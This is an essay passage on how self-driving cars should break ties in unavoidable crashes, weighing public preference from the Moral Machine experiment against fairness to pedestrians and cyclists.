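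Awad and colleagues want policymakers to know what the public thinks because people may reject cars that offend them. *The Moral Machine experiment* says that AI ethics must be "at least cognizant of public morality", which is a more modest aim than letting the public vote on every crash. In their reply, they call it extremely unlikely that policymakers would let cars discriminate by social status. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* develops the argument about public rejection. Even if philosophers could identify the best program, it would do no good if people refused to use cars that followed it.

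Strong objections deserve attention because, if self-driving cars crash less than human drivers, a tie-breaking rule that kept many people from using them could lead to far more deaths than it prevented. This concern gives little reason to act on a mild preference for inaction over a random draw, since few people would reject a safer car over a rule it would almost never use.

The argument also gives most influence to people who buy or ride in the cars. A cyclist can refuse to ride in a self-driving car but can't avoid sharing the road with one. If regulators chose a tie-breaker by majority vote, people who mostly travel by car could outvote those who walk or cycle and choose a rule that puts the risk on them.

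Public preference is a stronger reason to choose one rule over another when both are lawful, cause the same expected harm and don't regularly put one group at greater risk. Alternating between sides and drawing at random can both meet these conditions, so a regulator could reasonably adopt whichever one people preferred after hearing how each works. Holding course doesn't meet the last condition if pedestrians are usually in front of the car. A survey showing that 76% of people would accept holding course doesn't settle whether pedestrians should bear the extra risk.
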